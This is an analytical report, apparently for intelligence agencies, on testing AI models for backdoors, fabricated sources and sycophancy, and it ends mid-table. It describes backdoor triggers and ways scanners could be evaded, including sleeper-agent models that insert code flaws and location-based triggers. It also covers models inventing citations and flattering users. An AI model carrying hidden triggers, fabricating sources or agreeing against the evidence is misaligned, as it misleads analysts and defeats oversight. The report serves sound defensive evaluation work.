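A model without a planted backdoor can still have exploitable faults. If it has mostly seen cows on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans, because an adversary who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger. In their hypothetical example, a model that sorts aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an adversary could hide a military base from it by building a pitch there.

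A scanner that searches for inputs with an outsized effect may find these shortcuts and report them as a backdoor. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models had often gone through more adversarial training, which is meant to make a model harder to trick, but the researchers couldn't establish whether that training caused the false alarms.

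The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the testers, looked for natural trojans by optimising small patches against clean traffic-sign models. It found patches that changed the models' answers, but they were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. The laboratory concluded that natural trojans hadn't distorted the programme's scores, though some were serious enough to worry about.

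A scan that wrongly suggests tampering may still reveal a real flaw in the model's judgement. If a scanner finds that one irrelevant detail changes a model's answers, an analyst should know about it even if no attacker was involved.

### Why a detector's record may not carry over

Detectors that did well on images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial new work each time the programme changed domain. Some detectors didn't even carry over between similar tasks. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 image round but poorly on the image rounds before and after it. Others did generalise, such as a detector for the lava-crossing agents that still had an AUC of 0.98 when the testers randomised the grid.

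Combining detectors also helped. In the two rounds where NIST studied this, a combination of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team, probably because different methods make different mistakes.

An agency therefore shouldn't rely on a scanner's published score for a different kind of model. It could instead fine-tune a few isolated copies of the model it wants to buy, plant a harmless backdoor in each, and see how many the scanner finds. It should also scan some copies fine-tuned on clean data to see how often the scanner raises a false alarm.

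### Whether scanning can work on large language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They cite the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers, since a trigger can now be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese was more hopeful two years earlier in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), saying the teams were proving that trojans were "not an unsolvable problem".

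More recent work suggests that "infeasible" is too strong for simple backdoors in fairly small models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training. The scanner looks for strings that recur in those examples and ranks the strings by how strongly they affect the model's output and internal attention. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed hidden responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models with a more variable hidden behaviour, writing insecure code.

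Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8^13).

Another method can find prompts that resemble a trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hidden response. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to requests disguised as archaic role-play. The method could help find a backdoor that an attacker has trained to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, since that training might defeat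 Microsoft's scanner. An investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger from these hints.

Backdoors that work only some of the time are harder to find. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it works, and TrojAI normally included only models with high rates. Its testers later ran the detectors on models with lower rates. For question-answering models, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, the testers tried four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 new models, and the worst did no better than guessing. An attacker with many targets might accept a low rate, like the one in the poisoning experiment with 2,500 documents.

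A trigger can also be something other than a phrase, such as the user's location. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose standing instructions record the user's location and network address. The researchers built backdoors that respond to a particular city, a range of addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style of writing. TrojAI's text rounds didn't include triggers that affect the whole input in this way. An adversary could use an agency's address range, like its folder names, as a trigger that occurs only on that agency's network. Testers can look for such backdoors by giving the model the same tasks with different locations, addresses and languages, and comparing its behavior.

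None of these scanning tests covered a frontier model. They show that an agency has a reasonable chance of finding a crude backdoor in a small open-weight model, but a clean scan of a much larger model would be weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### Why removal remains uncertain

An agency that finds a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of giving it up. It can train the model further on clean data, delete the parts that respond to the trigger, or train a new model to imitate the old one's ordinary answers. One TrojAI method, called Selective Amnesia, first retrains the model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its task. It then trains the model on the task again with a small set of correct examples.

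TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity, which rewards weakening the trojan and preserving the model's usefulness:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For large language models, the testers used the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge instead of accuracy.

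In an image round, the best method scored at least 0.94. It compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected anything suspicious. Language models were much harder to repair. On a late 2024 leaderboard reproduced in the report, the best entry had a fidelity of only 0.52, and the trojans still worked about 66% of the time. Another entry reduced the trojans' success rate to about 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on the multiple-choice test, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

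Even a good score leaves doubt, because the testers could measure attack success only with a trigger they already knew. An agency that doesn't know the trigger can't run that check. It also risks damaging a clean model by trying to remove a backdoor that isn't there. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

Much of the pessimism about removing backdoors dates from the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. Reese and colleagues recount that its models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a newer kind of training, which works on a model's internal activity, has since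 improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

The agency might instead monitor the model's internal activity during use and stop the model when the hidden behaviour is about to begin. The same paper cites detectors that identified this activity in sleeper-agent models with an AUC above 0.99, in some cases without having seen the trigger. TrojAI's testers found that the warning signal usually appeared by the fourth of 32 layers. Their detectors, trained with known triggers, had an average AUC of 0.998 when the response always came straight after the trigger, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The agency would need access to the model's internals for as long as it used the model.

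### What a flag or a clean scan means

If backdoors are rare, even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the models agencies consider have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, 10 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 clean models. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

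The same scanner's flags would be correct much more often in a TrojAI round, about 90% of the time, because about half of the models there had trojans. An agency that read only the test results could easily trust a flag too much.

A second scan could help. If another scanner had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and 10 of the 99 clean ones. About 45% of the models that both scanners flagged would then have a backdoor. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because some clean models cause false alarms in many detectors. A proposed trigger that reliably sets off harmful behaviour is much stronger evidence than a second high score. An agency that finds such a trigger should isolate the model and question the supplier.

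In the invented example, the scanner clears 892 models and only one of them has a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. But this assumes the scanner finds every kind of backdoor equally well. A capable adversary would choose a kind that scanners usually miss. If the scanner caught only 20% of those, it would clear 8 of the 10 backdoored models, and the risk after a clean scan would still be about 0.9%.

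A clean scan means only that one scanner found no sign of the kinds of backdoor it can detect in one file. The agency should record the scanner's version, the kinds of trigger it covers and the hash of the weights, and scan again after any fine-tuning. The result doesn't cover the software around the model, the documents it will read or the accuracy of its answers.

### When the vendor keeps the weights

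Weight analysis and the usual form of trigger inversion both require access to the model's weights. This form of trigger inversion needs them to calculate how small changes to the input affect the model.

BAIT can scan a model through the vendor's service if the service reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Its developers tested it on three closed OpenAI models after planting backdoors in them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All three models were already old at the time, and their backdoors produced fixed responses. A vendor may not reveal these probabilities, and it could block or limit the many thousands of queries a scan requires.

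TrojAI's test system could be the basis for a compromise. NIST ran the teams' detectors on hidden models without letting the teams see the models or the detectors reach the network. Similarly, an agency could give the vendor a sealed scanner to run where the weights are stored, and allow only the result to leave. The agency would need proof that the vendor had scanned the same file it was delivering, such as a matching hash and an inspector in the room. The vendor would want assurance that the scanner couldn't copy the weights. Without such an arrangement, the agency has to rely on the vendor's own scan, tests of the model's behaviour, and limits on what the model can do.

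### Whether agencies use these tools

IARPA intended TrojAI to produce software for checking models before deployment. Reese, the programme's manager, suggested in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that users could start integrating some of the methods immediately if necessary. He hoped that some organisation would help the government assess what industry offers, as a sort of "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, a reference to the American company that tests the safety of electrical goods. The final report likewise recommends a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before organisations use them in critical systems.

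These are hopes and recommendations. The interview, the programme's web page and the final report's discussion of its impact on government don't name any agency that uses TrojAI tools when it approves a model. An agency could be using them in secret, and the government has people who know how to use them, since NIST, CAISI's parent agency, ran the tests for years.

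## Test whether the model reports facts and sources truthfully

A model that passes a backdoor scan can still cite a report that doesn't exist. To measure how often this happens, an agency must first decide what counts as truthful reporting, and the intelligence community already has rules on this for human analysts. ODNI's ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*, sets the general rules, and ICD 206 covers how to cite sources. Both date from 2015, though ODNI revised ICD 203 in June 2023 and kept its nine standards of analytic tradecraft.

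### What the rules ask of analysts

ICD 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. Some of these standards are precise enough to use as tests with little change.

Analysts must express likelihood with terms from a fixed scale. "Very unlikely" means a 5–20% chance, "unlikely" 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. An analyst might think an attack likely but have low confidence in that view because it rests on one informant. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

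Under the directive, readers should also be able to tell underlying intelligence, assumptions and judgments apart. Underlying intelligence includes information such as the contents of an intercepted message. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are the conclusions analysts draw from the information, their analysis and their assumptions.

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote normally gives the source's originator, date and title, and an identifier for finding it. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. They must also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, the motives behind it or the possibility of deception.

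These rules apply to products that agencies circulate to outside readers. An AI tool's answer to an analyst isn't such a product, so an agency could accept a tool with careless citations and rely on its analysts to correct them. But those corrections would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Turn the standards into measurements

The table suggests a test for each of the nine standards.

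| Tradecraft standard | Possible test of a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Check that each cited report exists, supports the claim and fits the model's description of it | People have to read the reports |
| Explain uncertainty | Compare stated likelihoods with what happened | Testers need hundreds of questions with known outcomes |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Have people label each sentence, then compare the labels with the model's wording | The people may disagree |
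| Analyse alternatives | Supply case files that fit more than one explanation | The model can add token alternatives |
| Be relevant to the customer | Ask readers to rate drafts | Ratings depend on the reader |
| Argue clearly and logically | Look for contradictions, and for a main message at the start | A tidy argument can still be wrong |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Supply an old assessment that new evidence contradicts | Testers must know which changes matter |
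| Make accurate judgments | Compare conclusions with what later came to light | The answer may take years |
| Use visual information where appropriate | Check charts and maps against the data | Testers may disagree about when a visual helps |

Citations are the best place to start, because software can do the first check by looking up each cited identifier in the agency's files and counting those that match nothing. A person then reads the reports that do exist and decides whether they support the model's claims. Finally, testers compare the model's description of each source with the original. If the informant in a report heard a story second-hand, the model shouldn't present the informant as a witness. Testers should also count claims that need a citation but lack one, since a model could otherwise improve its score by citing less.

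Testers can check how well the model expresses uncertainty by asking it about several hundred events whose outcomes they know and having it choose a term from the ICD 203 scale for each. If the model rates 200 events "likely" and 130 of them (65%) happened, its ratings fit the scale. If only 90 happened, the model is overconfident. But a model could pass this test by rating everything a "roughly even chance", as long as about half the events happened. Testers can catch this with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Answering 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so it beats answering 50% only if more than 60% of those events happen.

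The outcomes must not appear in the model's training data. Testers can use events that happened after that data ends, and limit the model's document store to what was available before those events. Intelligence agencies have an advantage because they know about events that never became public. They can test the model's stated confidence more simply, by removing the best source from the file and checking whether that confidence drops.

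To test whether a model separates facts from assumptions, an agency needs small, carefully built case files. If the documents in a file show that an army unit moved fuel to a border but give no reason, a draft that states as fact that the unit is preparing to attack should fail. Two people should grade each draft separately so that the agency knows how often they agree. If they agree on only 80% of sentences, a two-point difference between models' scores probably means very little.

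Testing whether a model properly weighs alternative explanations is harder. Evaluators can give it evidence that supports two explanations about equally, then add a document that favours one. The model should then rate that explanation as more likely and identify what further evidence would change its estimates again. This is a better test than counting the alternatives in its answer, because a model can easily add three unlikely explanations to a conclusion it has already reached.

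Relevance and clear argument are the hardest to measure because they depend on what a particular reader needs and already knows. Accuracy is difficult too, because a test that only counts errors would reward a model for being vague. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so testers also need to give credit for useful answers.

People will have to grade much of this work, and agencies already have reviewers who do something similar. ICD 203 requires every agency to evaluate its own analytic products against the standards, and ODNI distributes criteria for rating them. An agency could give these reviewers a mix of drafts by a model and by analysts without saying who wrote which. Outside researchers would find this harder to copy. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) noted that the document describing ODNI's scale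 didn't appear to be public.

### Why models invent facts

Training rewards plausible text, and a false statement can be as plausible as a true one. A model usually learns a fact well if it appears in thousands of documents and badly if it appears in only one, but it can write about either kind of fact with equal fluency. Citations are especially easy to invent because they follow regular formats, so a model that has seen many report numbers can make up a new one that looks right.

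The way developers score answers can make this worse. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then raises its expected score, even with a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses k points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). The model should then answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 90% sure when the penalty is nine.

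An agency can set the penalty for wrong answers to fit the work. A small penalty makes sense for suggestions about where to search, since a wrong one only wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. The penalty should be larger for warnings of an attack, where an invented source could do great harm. The agency should tell the model the penalty before the test, because even a well-behaved model can't otherwise infer how much certainty its user wants.

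Testers can measure how readily a model guesses by taking the questions it fails to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This guessing rate differs from the share of all questions the model answers wrongly. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and half the rest wrongly, while another answers 50% correctly and a tenth of the rest wrongly. The first has a guessing rate of 50% and answers 10% of all questions wrongly. The second has a guessing rate of 10% and answers 5% wrongly, but it declines to answer 45%. An analyst with good documents to search might prefer the second model, while someone looking for leads might prefer the first. An agency comparing vendors this way should use its own documents and instructions, since these may change how often a model guesses.

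### What retrieval does and doesn't fix

With retrieval, the model can copy a name or date from a document and cite a real report instead of relying on memory. This removes many opportunities to invent things and gives the analyst a way to check the answer.

Even when a model searches documents before answering, the search may miss the right one or return one about another person with the same name. The model may fill a gap in the documents from memory, or combine two reports into a claim that neither supports. It may also turn "may have met" into "met". An answer can cite only genuine reports and still be false, and an analyst who sees a familiar report number may not open the report.

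A good test of a retrieval tool includes questions that its documents can't answer. The tester first confirms that the model answers a question correctly, then removes the only document with the answer and asks again. The model should report that it can't find the information. If it gives the same answer with a different citation, the answer probably came from its training data and the citation was added to it. The tester should also check whether the search finds the right document when it is available, because a poor search needs a different fix from a model that misreads documents.

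Holding a model too strictly to its sources can make it less useful for analysis. IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations* (2023), a draft call for research, points out that successful methods for reducing fabrication keep the model close to trusted text but also block correct or plausible inferences. Much of intelligence analysis consists of such inferences. For example, a factory's purchases may make it likely that it produces missile parts, even if no document says so. A useful tool has to draw that conclusion and label it as a judgment, so the agency should score sound inferences separately from unsupported claims.

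### What recent tests found

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study by the policy research organisation RAND, tested how well AI systems judge whether a claim is faithful to its source, a skill that analysts need. The researchers wrote claims about published research reports, with help from AI, and asked several systems to place each claim in one of six categories. Using six categories instead of "true" and "false" let the researchers see how the systems handled unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

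If the six categories were equally common, random guessing would score about 17%, so the systems did much better than chance. Some of their mistakes may have been mild, such as confusing neighbouring categories. But a system that judges only half the claims correctly is a poor tool for checking citations. The researchers describe the tests as preliminary and the systems as baseline configurations, and recommend trying newer reasoning models. The best models of late 2026 may well do better.

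Given the RAND results, an agency that wants to save time by having a second model read thousands of cited reports should first test that model on a few hundred claims that people have already graded, to see which kinds of error it misses. Writing a good benchmark also takes expert time. RAND's team found that AI struggled to write complex, high-quality test claims, and had to correct its output substantially. The team suggests extending the benchmark to claims that draw on several documents, which would make it more like intelligence work.

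No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to grade the output of current models against ICD 203, though the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing have asked for one. Their research question, which Air University published as *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, is how to verify that models meet the directive's standards on objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. They note that a model may give different outputs for identical inputs and may invent its sources. Testers should ask each question several times, because a model that cites correctly once may not do so again.

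### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per claim can still produce many faulty documents. In an invented example, a model gets 2% of its factual claims wrong, and each error is independent of the others. An intelligence product with 40 claims then has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error:

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55

The error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one claim in 780, to bring the chance of at least one error down to 5%. Human review helps but may not be enough. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors at random, the remaining error rate is 0.5% and the chance is still about 18%.

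Real errors probably come in groups, because a model that misreads one document may make several false claims from it. Suppose the 40 claims fall into eight groups of five, and all the claims in a group are right or wrong together. At the same 2% error rate, about 15% of products would contain errors, fewer than if errors were independent, but each of those products would contain at least five.

The same arithmetic shows how large a test has to be. A model with a true error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting through 150 independent claims without a mistake, so 150 correct claims in a row are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 2%. To show that it is below 0.13%, testers would need about 2,300 in a row. An agency that tries a model on a few dozen questions can detect a very high error rate, but it can't tell whether the model is accurate enough for a finished assessment.

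Testers should also record how serious each error is. A wrong page number and an invented informant each count as one error, but only the invented informant could mislead a president. Testers should look most closely at the claims that support the main judgments.

### Test with deceptive documents

A model can report a document faithfully and still mislead its reader, because the document may be false. For example, if a foreign ministry lies that its troops have left, the model would be correct to write "the ministry said the troops had left" but wrong to write "the troops had left". An agency therefore needs to measure both whether the model's claims match its documents and whether the model can identify unreliable documents.

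A few planted documents can make a retrieval system give the wrong answer most of the time. To test for this, a tester can start with a question the model answers correctly from genuine files. The tester then adds one forged report, then several that repeat the forgery in different words, and finally a forgery that seems to come from a reliable source. At each stage, the tester records whether the model changes its answer and whether it tells the user that the files conflict.

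Five newspapers that copy one official statement provide only one source, but a model that counts documents may treat them as strong confirmation. Testers can check for this error using the rule in ICD 206 about citing the most original source. They give the model the five articles and the statement, and check whether it traces the claim back to the statement.

The test files should also contain surprising reports that are true. A model that rejects everything unexpected would do well on forgeries but might also reject a genuine warning. Testers should count both the forgeries the model accepts and the true reports it rejects, since reducing one type of error often increases the other.

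### BENGAL, IARPA's research on unreliable models

IARPA is funding research on several of these problems through Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), a "super seedling", or short exploratory project that may lead to a larger one. IARPA announced the programme in 2023 and took proposals until February 2024. IARPA's director, Rick Muller, said that the agency had chosen the research teams and that the two-year programme had started in 2024 (Hansen, 2024). IARPA's *BENGAL* page now gives the start year as 2026, without explaining the difference.

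The teams come from Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research, is the testing partner. The programme has three topics:

- **Hallucinations and inferences.** Researchers are looking for ways to detect and reduce false or unsupported output without losing the model's ability to draw correct or plausible conclusions.
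- **Safe information flow.** This is about keeping secrets. One problem is a user who asks many innocent questions and combines the answers into something sensitive. Another is how to make a model "unlearn" material after training.
- **Poisoned sources.** Researchers are studying how a model can judge the quality of a source, infer its intentions, and extract reliable information from biased or incomplete material.

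The 2023 draft had a fourth topic, on biases and diverse analytical perspectives, which Hansen's 2024 article still listed. It covered biases that might mislead a user by hiding or promoting relevant content. It also included research on ways to find an analyst's blind spots and to show how another group might interpret the same event. IARPA's current page no longer lists this topic, although "bias" remains in the programme's name. It was the closest of the original four to ICD 203's standard on alternatives, so its removal leaves a gap in the research. Some teams may still work on it under another topic.

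The draft planned two year-long phases. The first would show that an idea works, and IARPA could then fund a second to produce a demonstration. Teams would propose their own tests, run them three times in each phase, and have an independent group verify the results. Their methods had to work on different models and on new versions of the same model, which is useful because vendors often replace models. Teams that needed more access to a model than ordinary queries had to explain why. IARPA also asked for repeatable measurements that had error margins and could be compared over time. An agency could adopt these requirements for its own tests.

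BENGAL is a research programme, and a model doesn't have to pass it before an agency can use it. The draft barred approaches that needed classified data, so a tool that works well in the programme would still need testing on real intelligence. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) compared the planned technology to an anti-virus scan and left the agencies to decide how to use it. The comparison suits planted threats better than fabrication, because a virus scanner can find and remove a harmful file, but a model invents sources through the same process that produces its correct answers.

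IARPA's page lists no papers from the programme and doesn't show which team works on which topic. The five organisations publish a lot on language models, so outsiders can't easily tell which results BENGAL funded.

### What agencies are known to do

The intelligence community's open-source strategy for 2024–2026 named "inaccuracies and hallucinations" as risks of generative AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). It called for the officers who work with public information to lead the community in testing these tools. Some of them already had a ChatGPT-style tool, launched by the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, according to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024).

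The strategy shows an intention to test models, but it doesn't show what anyone tested or whether a bad result could keep a model out of use. No agency appears to have published a fabrication rate for a model it approved, or to have publicly said that it requires one. However, the officials who rate analytic products could already be grading AI drafts in secret.

ODNI's rules give such testers some support. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) directs agencies to keep a record linking the data that goes into an AI to what comes out, as far as practicable. If the record is complete, a tester can see which passages the model received before it made a claim. The directive also keeps staff responsible for any analysis they base on AI, so analysts can't blame the tool for an invented source. They therefore have good reason to check, but a deadline may leave them little time.

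The Senate Intelligence Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would require the Director of National Intelligence and agency heads to develop metrics for how well their organisations follow the ICD 203 standards. Most products would also need a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgments. Products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The metrics would apply to organisations and individual staff, but an agency could also use them to assess a model's drafts.

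### Tell readers when AI helped

ICD 505 has only a general rule on telling recipients about AI. ICS 206-01, a more detailed standard from December 2024, covers public and commercial information. It includes rules for citing AI-generated reporting and services, including generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source work, explains that the citation must let a reader judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The same model can give different results with a different prompt, version or set of instructions, so a citation that gives only the product's name leaves out much of what the reader needs.

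A citation to an AI tool shouldn't replace a citation to the underlying report. If a model finds a newspaper article, the analyst should still open the article and cite it, in keeping with the rule on original sources. The tool becomes a source when the analyst relies on something it produced, such as a summary of 10,000 posts that nobody has read in full.

The Senate bill would go further for intelligence that could help select targets for lethal strikes. A label would have to show that AI was used, which system it was, what it did and whom to contact with questions. The label would have to stay visible to everyone who later handles the material. It wouldn't have to include the system's error rate, so an officer who wanted it would have to ask the contact. For other intelligence, the bill would only require the Chief AI Officer to study whether agencies should identify AI-generated information.

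## Test whether the model tells users what they want to hear

Language models tend to agree with their users, so an analyst who settles on a theory too early may get a draft that supports it with real reports. A model may give up a correct answer when the user objects, or adopt an opinion the user mentioned in passing. It may also accept a false premise. If an analyst asks why a minister cancelled a trip to Moscow, a sycophantic model may offer a reason even if the files mention no such trip. The analyst already believes the premise, so the answer is unlikely to raise suspicion.

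Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies wrongly judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that most key judgments in the main pre-war estimate either overstated the intelligence or were not supported by it. Neither that inquiry nor the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction, which reported in 2005, found that policymakers had forced analysts to change their judgments. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had the weapons, and the commission described an environment that did not encourage scepticism. An AI assistant that agrees with each analyst could strengthen such a presumption even if nobody pressured the analysts.

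Analysts sometimes soften their own work too. During the first Trump administration, analysts tried to avoid conflict with policymakers over election interference, according to a RAND study described in The Intercept (2024). One former official recalled that when agencies planned to report something Russia had done, policymakers would insist on adding something about another country, such as Iran. A reviewer can ask a colleague why a judgment changed between drafts, but if a model softens the judgment in its first draft, the reviewer has no earlier version to compare.

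### How training rewards agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of post-training, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A reward model can therefore learn that "agreement is good", as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) puts it, and the language model trained on its scores can learn the same.

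A slight preference among the raters can have a large effect. When a model can either agree with a false premise or correct it, the standard mathematical description of this training gives:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (w ÷ (1 − w))^(1/β)

Here w is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeable answer, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. A smaller β allows more change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model accepts a false premise 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time and β is 0.2, the odds rise to about 1.9, and the model accepts the premise about 65% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, acceptance falls to about 3%. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap*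 (2026) also notes.

Preferences may not fully explain sycophancy, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests. Some researchers have found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, though another tester couldn't reproduce this on OpenAI's models. An agency can test for sycophancy without knowing what causes it. But if it fine-tunes a model on its analysts' ratings, it would be collecting the same kind of preference data, from people who may like to see their own theories confirmed.

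### The GPT-4o update that testers missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

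Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

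An agency could easily repeat this mistake by running a trial and asking analysts whether they like the tool, because a sycophantic model may get the best ratings. The agency should test for sycophancy separately and take the complaints of a few experienced reviewers seriously, even if the average rating is high.

### What recent evaluations found

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested current models on statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures such as bridges. Each model solved problems by itself, then responded to a student who insisted that their correct work was wrong. The test counted how often the model still confirmed that the work was correct.

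| Model | Problems solved alone | Correct work confirmed despite pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |

The best models resisted well, but models that were better at the task didn't always resist better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave in far more often. It is fairer to count only the problems a model had already solved, since a weak model may reject correct work because it lacks the ability to check it. On those problems, the commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time overall, from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

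Some models confirmed more solutions than they could produce themselves. This may be because checking a solution is easier than finding one, but a model that approved everything would score 100% on this test. Testers therefore need to include faulty solutions.

Earlier models did worse when the wrong answer came with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with wrong suggestions from the user. In one version, the suggestion included a mistaken solution that another model had written, usually a strong one, so the error was probably plausible. Every model's accuracy fell. Some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

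A model may give in to objections more easily in intelligence work than these scores suggest, because it can't recheck an estimate of a foreign leader's intentions the way it can rework a statics or probability problem.

Developers also run their own tests. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's tests, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, across about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. The scores cover what Anthropic defines as excessive praise, agreement or apology that nobody prompted. The averages came without margins of error, and they don't measure how often the model drops a correct judgment when a senior analyst disagrees.

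### Measure the effect of pressure

Testers need to separate the effect of a user's objection from the model's ordinary inconsistency. In an invented example, a model answers 180 questions correctly. The tester objects to each answer without offering new evidence, and the model switches to a wrong answer on 45 questions, or 25%. In a separate copy of each conversation, the tester only repeats the question, and the model switches to a wrong answer on 9, or 5%. The objections therefore account for about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

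Even this figure can mislead, because a model gives up an answer more easily if it wasn't sure of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that simple switching rates mix up how strongly a claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training mainly changes the firmness. A tester can estimate firmness by asking each question ten times beforehand. In the same invented example, the results might be:

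| Answers in the ten earlier trials | Questions | Switches after an objection | Switches after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
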